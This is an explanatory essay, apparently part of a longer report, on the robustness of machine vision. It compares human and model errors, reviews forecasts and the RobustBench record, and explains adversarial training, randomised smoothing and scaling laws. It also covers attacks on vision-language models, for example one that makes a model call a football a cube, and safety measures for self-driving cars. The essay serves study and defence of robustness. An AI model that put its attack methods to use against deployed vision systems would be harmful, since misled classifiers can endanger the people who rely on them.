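Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the answers from 2021. Earlier comparisons had often averaged over easy pictures and pictures nobody could make out, and shared mistakes on the latter mean very little. Xu and colleagues therefore graded each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy, and left out the settings at which people were only guessing. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

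No model came near the human level, and Reznik and colleagues found much the same for adversarially trained networks. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like. On mildly distorted pictures, convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNet-50, made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers did, although the transformers were typically more accurate on clear pictures. On badly distorted pictures, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency fell almost to zero under blur and noise. The human level is based on only four people per setting, and none of the models is a frontier general model, so these results don't show how GPT-6 Astra compares with humans.

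*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared how often people and networks mistake one class for another in each direction. A network might, for example, call many blurred cats dogs but rarely call a dog a cat. Of the 120 possible pairs among 16 classes, 71% were lopsided in this way for people and 54% for networks, but the average imbalance in those pairs was 4 percentage points for people and 14 for networks. People's imbalances were therefore small and spread over many pairs, while the networks' wrong answers were concentrated in a few classes.

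Training on distorted pictures removed the strong imbalances in some networks, reducing the average imbalance to about 3 points, and made these networks more accurate than people. But their confusions were still concentrated on fewer pairs than people's. Part of the spread in people's confusions may be an artefact, because people sometimes press the wrong button and a single stray answer is enough to make a pair count as lopsided.

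People and machines also disagree about where one category ends and another begins. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) tested both on generated pictures that change gradually from one category to another. People and classifiers switched answers at different points. CORnet, a network modelled on the visual cortex, was not substantially more human-like than ordinary networks.

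General models resemble human vision only in part. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with several general models on the same search puzzles, which asked whether a particular object was present among others. Puzzles that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. But when the object was missing, people spent longer looking and answered accurately. In complex searches, the models heavily favoured one answer, "present" or "absent", whatever the picture showed.

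Some of the difference between machine and human vision may come from fine detail that models use and people don't. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), the simple step of removing this detail from pictures before they reach a model makes its behaviour more like people's.

Machines can also correctly classify pictures that people struggle to recognise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji altered CIFAR-10 pictures until they looked like coloured noise, while keeping a network's answers correct. The network stayed 100% accurate and almost completely confident. A second network, not used to make the pictures, classified only 48.5% of the most altered ones correctly, and five people in a pilot study also did worse than the first network. The second network did even worse with random noise of the same size, so the altered pictures still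 contained some usable information, but much of what the first network relied on was specific to it. Adversarial training didn't prevent this.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks, one of which was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each benchmark, forecasters competed for a share of $5,000 by predicting the best score that anyone would have reached by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The first year went as follows:

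| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| School, college and professional exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated progress. They were off by less than four points in one year, which is weak evidence by itself, but progress has stayed slow. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard now scores 75.28%, less than nine points above the best score in 2022. By contrast, Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best score in mathematics rose by another 19 points in a single year.

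Other forecasters made the same mistake about mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of general prediction. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best mathematics score would pass 55% by 2024. It reached 69.6% by June 2023. The AI experts did better, and Steinhardt, who had also begun making formal predictions, was close too. This record is a reason to doubt confident predictions that machines will take many years to learn some ordinary visual skill, but it is not a reason to doubt that progress against attackers will be slow.

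Predictions about AI as a whole have become much bolder. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported, in *'It's Soon'*, that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. A month later, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a more modest version before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

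If Hassabis's forecast for human cognitive abilities is right, machines should be able to count, search and interpret scenes about as well as people by around 2029. They might still be vulnerable to attacks, as KataGo was at Go. Hassabis has also proposed testing for general intelligence by seeing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, but a system could pass that test without being able to see.

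The forecasts could matter to vision indirectly. A system capable of original science might discover how to make vision robust much sooner than past progress would suggest. Robustness would then come from new research into the problem, rather than automatically with human-level sight.

### What "years away" can still mean

It is hard to argue that machine vision is still years from matching people's average skill on existing tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, less than seven months before GPT-6 Astra. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, the gap between Astra and people was smaller than Gemini's by 78% on visual logic puzzles, 61% on fine details, 27% on counting and 25% on visual recognition. However, two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and the last part of the gap may be the slowest to close.

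General generalisation is harder to judge because it includes changes that nobody has yet tested. Sceptics and optimists can keep disagreeing about how close it is until they agree on what would settle the question. One fair test would have outsiders invent new distortions after a model's release and show the same pictures to people, with enough time to look. LAION-C came close to this. Human-like mistakes would need a separate test, though an engineer who only wants correct answers may not care about them. Nobody has tracked frontier models against the level of agreement among people for long enough to say when they might reach it.

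Resistance to attack is the ability most likely to be years away. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about two percentage points a year since mid-2022. At that pace it would take about seven more years to reach the 90% that researchers estimate for people, and simply collecting more images looks like a poor way to speed this up. This linear forecast is crude, and one good idea could invalidate it. Even if it held, a network in the early 2030s would match people only on CIFAR-10, and only within the usual limit on how much an attack can change an image.

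## Improving robustness step by step through training

Engineers can make a network harder to fool without knowing how people see. They can list the changes it should withstand, train it on pictures altered in those ways, and then attack the trained network to measure the improvement. This brings benefits without waiting for a breakthrough. It would also be needed later, since a system that invisible noise can fool doesn't have general vision. The main doubt is whether gains against one kind of change lead to broader robustness.

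### Adversarial training

The most effective method so far is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it at that moment. Its aim is to find

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted alteration, and the outer minimisation finds the weights θ that make the average of these losses as small as possible. Nobody can solve either problem exactly, so training alternates between approximate solutions to each.

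Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10:

1. Start with a small random alteration of the picture.
2. For each of the 3,072 brightness values, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in that direction, and trim any total change larger than 8/255.
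4. Repeat the last two steps until there have been ten rounds.
5. Keep the picture's original label, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered version.

Ten moves of 2/255 could carry a value much further than the budget allows, so later rounds have room to reverse earlier ones.

The inner search takes most of the computation. Running a picture through the network once is called a forward pass, and working backwards to find how the weights should change takes about twice as much computation. An ordinary training step is therefore equivalent to about three forward passes. Each round of the attack is equivalent to about two, because it needs the gradient only for the picture and not for the weights, so ten rounds add up to 20. The recipe also compares the network's answers on the clean and altered pictures, which brings the total to 27. Adversarial training therefore takes about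 nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training.

Engineers can avoid most of this computation by using a single, larger attack step, but the network may then learn to resist that one step while remaining defenceless against attacks with more steps. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast method collapsed this way in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. The only method that did better used several attack steps and needed several times as much computation.

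Longer training can also reduce robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks partway through training and then falls significantly. More data is a natural remedy, since Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy does. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers now use image generators to make millions more.

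### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail. Randomised smoothing does give one. It turns any classifier into a more stable one by taking a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Classify each copy, and answer with the class that gets the most votes.
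3. From the votes, calculate a figure p that the winning class's true share almost certainly exceeds.

If p is more than half, no alteration with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this radius is the best possible from p alone. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. The worst case is a flat decision boundary, so the formula gives the same distance as the one Ford and colleagues used to predict the nearest mistake.

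With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, slightly more than the leaderboard's Euclidean budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The vote doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so one can apply the method to very large networks. But it is slow, because every answer needs many forward passes. The network also has to learn to classify noisy pictures well.

The guarantee is also much weaker against an attacker who can change every value by 8/255, which allows a total change of 1.74. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the guaranteed radius is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Covering 1.74 would require noise with σ of at least 0.46, almost half the full brightness range, and few thumbnails would still be recognisable.

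Other methods prove robustness to changes in each pixel value directly, but the resulting networks can be much less accurate on unaltered pictures. RobustBench lists a network from 2020 with a proof that it withstands every attack within 8/255 on 32.24% of the test pictures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the proof covers almost all the pictures on which the network is robust. The network classified only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

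### Training on varied distortions

To make models robust to natural changes in images, engineers usually add random blur, noise, colour shifts or other distortions to the training pictures and keep the labels the same. This adds almost no computation because it needs no search for the worst case. It lowers the average loss over the chosen distortions, whereas adversarial training lowers the maximum loss.

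In their 2018 study, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues also trained networks on distorted pictures. These networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did extremely badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not even help with noise that shifts every pixel slightly, although the two look similar to people.

Training on a broader mixture of distortions covers more conditions. Noise seems useful to include, since Ford and colleagues found that training on it also made networks moderately harder to attack. Such a mixture may be enough for a camera with a known set of problems, but it can't replace adversarial training, because random distortions rarely hit a network's weakest points.

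### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The history of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is the best evidence that incremental work pays. These are the highest scores on RobustBench for attacks of up to 8/255, arranged by the year in which each model appeared:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Training pictures beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Unlabelled photographs |
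| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Extra photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic pictures |

Madry and colleagues built the 2018 model, Peng and colleagues the 2023 model, and Bartoldson and colleagues the 2024 model. An ordinary network scores 0% under the same attacks. Accuracy on normal pictures rose along with accuracy under attack.

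The 2024 model still ranks first. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives as the record is the AutoAttack score of a modified version called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. An attack adapted to the modification lowered that score to 73.10%. Under such attacks, this version and MeanSparse versions of two other models, one of them for the harder CIFAR-100 benchmark, were all slightly less robust than the original models.

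On the corrected record, the best score has risen by about 1.6 points a year since mid-2022, rather than two, so a straight-line forecast would put 90% about ten years away instead of seven. The leaderboard's best score has not risen since 2024, but Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from that year, so the reason may be that researchers stopped submitting models. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

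Robust models are still less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared them with undefended networks of the same design and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Whether robustness is worth this loss depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the best undefended classifier is right on 99.5% of ordinary pictures and no attacked ones. The 2024 model is right on 93.68% of ordinary pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones, so it would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had altered more than about 7% of the pictures. The threshold would be lower where an error chosen by an attacker does more damage than an accidental one.

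On ImageNet, the top leaderboard entry in Bunzel's count scores 62.12% against attacks of up to 4/255. It is another MeanSparse model, so the figure deserves some caution. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did considerably better, with 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. Their largest network has about a billion weights and was trained on a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images.

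Training in stages reduced the computation needed. The network first trained on billions of shrunken pictures with weak attacks of one or two steps, then much more briefly on full-sized pictures with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, one-step attacks in the long first stage gave the same final robustness as three-step attacks. Training the largest network took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best model, but it would have taken about 250 times as much without these reductions.

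A larger network gained only 0.2 points when trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points when trained on a collection ten times the size. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a limit at the largest scale they tried. This is a better result than the CIFAR-10 record alone would suggest, because ImageNet's pictures are larger and its 1,000 classes include many that are easy to confuse.

### What more computation could buy

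Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training could go. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures from generators of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E.

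Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the dataset grow. Using ten times as many weights removes only about 42% of the first term. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. If the synthetic pictures were statistically indistinguishable from real ones, A would be 6.69, B 9.89 and E 0.48.

A second formula converts the loss L into robust accuracy, roughly 1.26 − 0.75L. With L = 0.48, this gives 90%, so even an infinitely large network trained on infinitely many perfect pictures would misclassify about one attacked picture in ten. When the training pictures come from one of the best generators available, E rises to 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84%.

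Getting close to the limit also takes an extremely large amount of computation. Training requires about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training examples. The record model, with 366 million weights and 500 million training examples, took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Matching people, whose accuracy Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰. That would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 busy for about 3,000 years, and the formula implies a network with trillions of weights.

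Most of that computation is needed for the last few percentage points. According to the same scaling law, 10²⁵ operations would give about 86% with perfect synthetic images, or 80% with synthetic images of the quality available. Training the largest language models of 2023 took roughly that many operations, so it is possible, but far too expensive for classifying small images into ten categories.

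The formula was useful in practice because it showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues rebalanced the two and beat the robustness of a 2023 model by about a point, with the same computation and less than a third of the weights. This was good evidence that the formula worked near the scales they had tested.

The figure of 10³⁰ is much less certain, because it extends the law to more than a billion times the computation of the runs it is based on. It also assumes one family of networks and one way of training. A better algorithm would change the numbers in the formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures. Their forecast is strong evidence against simply scaling up today's method, but it doesn't rule out finding a better one through incremental research.

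### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

To find out why the predicted limit was below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. Three team members classified the altered pictures, and later the originals, and recorded their confidence each time. They got about 64% of the altered ones right. Assuming they would also have recognised the other 7,371 pictures, which the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%.

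Some attacks had clearly changed what the picture showed. The researchers called an altered picture valid if at least two of four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the full test set. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. For example, a horse might look like a dog, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255.

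Removing the invalid pictures raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Part of the human increase is automatic, because the rule removes pictures that people got wrong. The model's score also had to rise, because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among its mistakes.

The estimate of 90% is rough for other reasons. All three participants worked on the project. They also misread more than a tenth of the original pictures, so some of their errors came from poor thumbnails and not from the attack. The altered pictures were designed to fool a network rather than the participants. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on a more robust network might fool more people, which would lower the human score.

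The close match between human accuracy and the scaling law's limit may therefore be partly a coincidence. But the main finding is convincing, because some of the altered pictures plainly show a different animal from the original. A network would have to mislabel these pictures to get a perfect score on the benchmark.

### Attacks that training did not cover

A stronger objection to incremental work is that an attacker can switch to a different kind of change. In 2019, Kang and colleagues tested networks with computed fog, snow and elastic warping as well as the usual pixel changes. They found that training against one kind of change did not always protect against another, and sometimes made the other more damaging. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with several measures of distance, and also reports failures that the usual test misses.

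For example, Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet model only on attacks that limit the change to each colour value, but also tested it under two other limits. When the Euclidean change was limited to 2, robust accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 70.4%. It fell to 46.7% when the changes could add up to 75, which is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. An attacker who could choose among all three limits would therefore reduce robust accuracy to 46.7% or lower.

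Scores under different limits are hard to compare, because an attack allowed a total change of 75 may simply be more powerful. Kang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each network with one trained specifically against the attack being tested. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the drop to 46.7% how much of the weakness comes from narrow training.

The same tests also provide the best evidence against the objection. Among models trained only on the usual attack, the previous best score against changes adding up to 75 was 33.8%. More data and a larger network raised it by 12.9 points without any training on that kind of attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that modest changes to a network's first layers and training also helped more against limits the network hadn't been trained on than against the one it had. Training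 against one kind of attack therefore gives some protection against others, and progress on the standard test can increase that protection.

Engineers can also train against several kinds of attack at once by letting the inner search choose from a larger set of alterations. This takes more computation and may lower clean accuracy further, but it helps against attacks that engineers can list in advance. It doesn't address the ones they leave out. All of these limits apply to changes in pixel values, so success within them is weak evidence of robustness to fog or low contrast, where Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks worse.

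Incremental gains make particular attacks harder, and sometimes related ones too, but nothing yet suggests that enough such gains would make a network generalise broadly. Reznik and colleagues also found that higher scores do not make networks classify more like people.

### Too much invariance

A network can also be too stable. Suppose x is a picture of a horse, and z is a picture of a dog that lies within the perturbation budget of x. A network that resists every permitted change to x must give the same answer for both:

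f(z) = f(x) = "horse".

It then gets z wrong because it has learned to ignore a difference that matters. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made pictures of this kind from handwritten digits. They changed each digit slightly so that people saw a different number, while networks built to withstand attacks kept their original answer. Some of these networks came with a proof that their answer would stay the same within a certain range of changes, and the altered digits were inside that range. The proof was correct, but it did not guarantee that the answer would stay right. They found that defences against ordinary attacks made this opposite kind of error worse.

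Randomised smoothing has the same weakness if its radius is too large. Adversarial training can even teach a network this error. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example in which the weaker attack used in training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The label stayed "horse", so the network learned to ignore some of the features that distinguish the two animals.

Choosing a smaller budget reduces the problem. Handwritten digits are a severe case because researchers usually allow changes of up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 0.03, and at that level most attacked pictures still fit their labels. But no single budget can suit every picture, since a few faint edges may be all that separates a distant deer from a horse, while a large red truck would still be recognisable after much bigger changes.

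Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks and benchmarks to exclude pictures that have lost their original meaning. This would help correct the present scoring, which counts "dog" as an error even when an attack has made a horse look like a dog to both people and the network. A network that still answered "horse" would score higher. The human test can't show how common this excessive invariance is, because nobody checked the 7,371 pictures on which the network kept its answer. AutoAttack doesn't look for such cases either, because it searches only for changes that alter the network's answer.

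Deciding which changes to a picture matter requires knowing what the picture shows, which is close to the problem that advocates of human-like vision want to solve. People can judge the changes in a benchmark of 10,000 thumbnails, but not in the billions of altered pictures in a large training run. Incremental work will probably need a better model of human judgement to make these decisions, even if it never needs one for anything else.

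### Reasoning with a robust image encoder

The two approaches may also work better together. General models usually have an image encoder, which turns pixels into internal signals, and a language model, which reasons about those signals. Longer reasoning can resemble the human-like understanding that Borji and others hope for, because the model can check an animal's beak, legs and surroundings before it answers. But this reasoning gave little protection to the commercial models described earlier. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it helps mainly when the encoder has already learned to withstand attacks.

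One example is an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. A model with an ordinary encoder described it as a colourful picture of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only this description, answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. A model with a robust encoder described a black bird in water. From that description, Claude answered "redshank", another bird, after brief reasoning and "American coot" after longer reasoning.

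To test the idea more systematically, they used 200 pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. Three versions of the same model had to choose the right label from 30. The first had an ordinary encoder, the second an encoder briefly trained on attacks of up to 2/255, and the third had trained on attacks of up to 8/255 from the start. The table gives accuracy without and with written reasoning:

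| Attacks used in training | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Up to 2/255 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Up to 8/255 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped all three models on clean pictures. On attacked pictures, the ordinary model lost about half of that benefit, while the two robust models kept all of it. McDonald and colleagues count only the robust models' gains on attacked pictures as statistically significant. But with reasoning, the ordinary model got 13 more attacked pictures right and the briefly trained one 19 more, a difference of six out of 200, so this table alone is weak evidence that reasoning helps robust models more. Training the encoder improved results on attacked pictures much more than reasoning did.

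Two much larger models with ordinary encoders, Llama 3.2 with 90 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, also gained little from reasoning about attacked pictures. Their size evidently did not make up for the lack of a robust encoder. On a harder test with 1,000 possible labels, Llama improved from 27.0% to 27.5% and Qwen from 13.0% to 18.0%.

Another experiment used stronger attacks, in which the attacker knew the model's weights and tried to make it misdescribe an object, for example by calling a football a cube. As a defence, the prompt included a sentence that described the object correctly, repeated up to five times, and told the model to trust it. With changes of up to 64/255, the attack on the most robust model took 25.4 steps on average without the defence and 63.2 with five repetitions. For the ordinary model, the figures were 6.2 and 7.4. With changes of up to 16/255, the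 attacker never fooled the most robust model within 100 steps, and the defence now helped the briefly trained model, raising its average from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

This experiment is weaker evidence about vision than its numbers make it seem, because repeating the right answer in the prompt isn't reasoning about a picture. The attack budget of 64/255 is also about a quarter of the full brightness range. Successful attacks on the most robust model made the ball look visibly box-like, so the altered picture partly supported the wrong answer.

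The closest test of real reasoning used InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Thousands of words of reasoning made it significantly more accurate on the 200 attacked pictures, but only after the researchers had hardened its encoder. In one case, the hardened model correctly identified a weevil, and its reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning concluded that there was no snout, which led to a wrong answer. But the pictures had been altered in advance to fool other models, so the result doesn't show how the hardened encoder would perform if attacked directly.

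More hardening did not always make reasoning more useful. Some versions of the InternVL encoder were more resistant to attack but less accurate on clean pictures, and these gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already captured most of the available improvement. Alternatively, those encoders may have discarded details that the language model could have used. Combining the two methods would therefore require an encoder that ignores an attacker's noise but still detects fine details, such as the weevil's snout.

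## Building safe systems around imperfect vision

A self-driving car has to avoid hitting things, but it doesn't have to recognise everything a person would. Engineers can work on this without improving the network that reads the car's camera images. They can add other sensors, let the car stop when it is unsure, keep it away from difficult places, give it human help, or change the things it has to look at. Each method assumes something about how vision fails, and most of these assumptions hold better for natural changes than for attacks.

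### Several kinds of sensor

Radar measures distance with radio waves, and lidar does so with laser pulses. Fog and glare that blind a camera affect radar much less, so a car with both a camera and radar may still detect an obstacle that the camera misses.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one obstacle in a million. But if one miss in ten has a cause that makes both sensors fail, both will miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends heavily on how independent the failures are.

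A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will also brake for false alarms from both. That may be acceptable. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

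Extra sensors help less when the car has to interpret what it detects. Radar can't read a road sign, and lidar can locate a row of traffic cones without revealing that the lane behind them is closed.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, which means giving an answer only when it is confident enough. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and S the cost of stopping instead. The car should stop when

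p × C > S.

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of a crash if it keeps going is above 0.1%. The network must then estimate its own reliability to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Yet ordinary networks are often highly confident about images that look like noise to people. An attacker can also target the confidence score, as in the attack that made CLIP treat unfamiliar pictures as familiar.

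Stopping has its own risks, too. S is small in a car park but large in the fast lane of a freeway.

### Restricting where the system operates

Engineers call a car Level 4 if it can drive itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as in particular cities or types of weather. A Level 5 car could drive itself under all conditions, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

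Restricting where a self-driving car operates, and in what conditions, makes generalisation easier because the company can map every street in the area, collect training data there and test the car on the same roads. But a person or the car itself has to notice when conditions are outside those limits.

The robotaxi company Waymo ran into this problem with floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and carried on. Waymo did not yet have a final software fix, but the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. A month later, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars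 driving into flooded areas. Waymo had been able to restrict its cars quickly, but the restriction's effectiveness depended on how well the company could predict where roads would flood.

### Human assistance

People can help from a remote control centre or from the driver's seat. Remote staff can advise a car that has stopped in front of something confusing, provided the car recognises that it needs help. They are less useful in an emergency, because a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds.

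A driver in the car can react faster, but only if they are paying attention. IIHS warns that supervising an automated car is monotonous enough to cause attention fatigue, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A more reliable system could make this worse by giving its driver less to do.

### Objects that machines recognise easily

Salman and colleagues, who designed the landing pad for a simulated drone, leave the network alone and change the object. An attacker looks for the alteration that raises the network's loss the most. They look for one that lowers it:

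min over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y).

To make a sticker for racing cars, for example, their program pastes a patch onto training pictures of the cars at random positions and angles. After each picture, it adjusts the patch's colours to make the network more confident in the right answer.

A patch covering 5% of the picture raised a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3%. On pictures with added blur, noise and other corruptions, the average gain was 31.7 percentage points, although neither the network nor the patch had trained on those corruptions. Salman and colleagues also printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to household objects and photographed the objects with a phone:

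| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy plane | 67% | 83% |

These percentages are all consistent with 18 photographs per object, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The patch also works more like a label than an aid to seeing the object. It exploits the same sensitivity that attackers use, and a racing-car patch on a coffee pot might well make the network classify the pot as a racing car. The method is therefore promising for coping with snow and bad cameras, but not for defending against attackers, who could print patches of their own.

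This approach also requires control over the objects. A drone operator owns the landing pad and a factory owns its parts, but nobody can put stickers on every child and dog that might run into a road. Highway agencies could use the idea for cones and closure signs, which they already design to be easy for people to see.

### Attacks that people would really make

How well these systems need to resist attack depends on what attackers would actually do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on defences has studied an abstract game unrelated to any specific security problem. In this game, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable, and found no compelling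 example. Their more realistic attackers have other constraints:

- Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the video or film it from a television to get past a copyright filter.
- A person banned from a building has to look like a real person to the guards, but can use any disguise that fools the face recognition system.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the whole image from scratch.
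- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything at all.

In their best-known example, an attacker computes a subtle pattern of stickers to make self-driving cars misread a stop sign. This takes expertise and may not work on a real car, and it is much easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Wind also knocks signs down, and some people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a safe car must already cope with signs that are missing or in the wrong place. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, so a network trained to resist invisible changes could misread more ordinary signs and make the car less safe.

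The argument is convincing about what to build first, since a map of stop sign locations would help against stickers, bags and wind. But small changes still matter. An attacker who may change anything can also choose a small change, so a network that fails within the usual pixel budget will fail against this attacker too. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. A subtle attack could also spread further than knocking down signs one at a time, because a printed pattern that fools one car might fool every car running the same software.

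### Two approaches to driving

Tesla and Waymo differ in how much they rely on a car's vision. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which people can use on roads across the country. In May 2021, it announced that it would remove the forward radar from two of its models and rely on cameras. The reasoning is that people drive mainly by sight, so a car with good enough vision could do the same almost anywhere. But 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, cites Tesla's website as stating that FSD can navigate, steer, change lanes and park, but that a driver still has to supervise it.

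Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, uses nearly all the methods described above. Its robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, follow detailed maps, can call on remote staff and stay within approved areas. The company expands in steps, including trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

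### Waymo's crash rate

The most useful independent study is by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS. They had to make two very different sets of records comparable. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while more than half of all crashes in the United States never reach the police. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% might qualify. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles:

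| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
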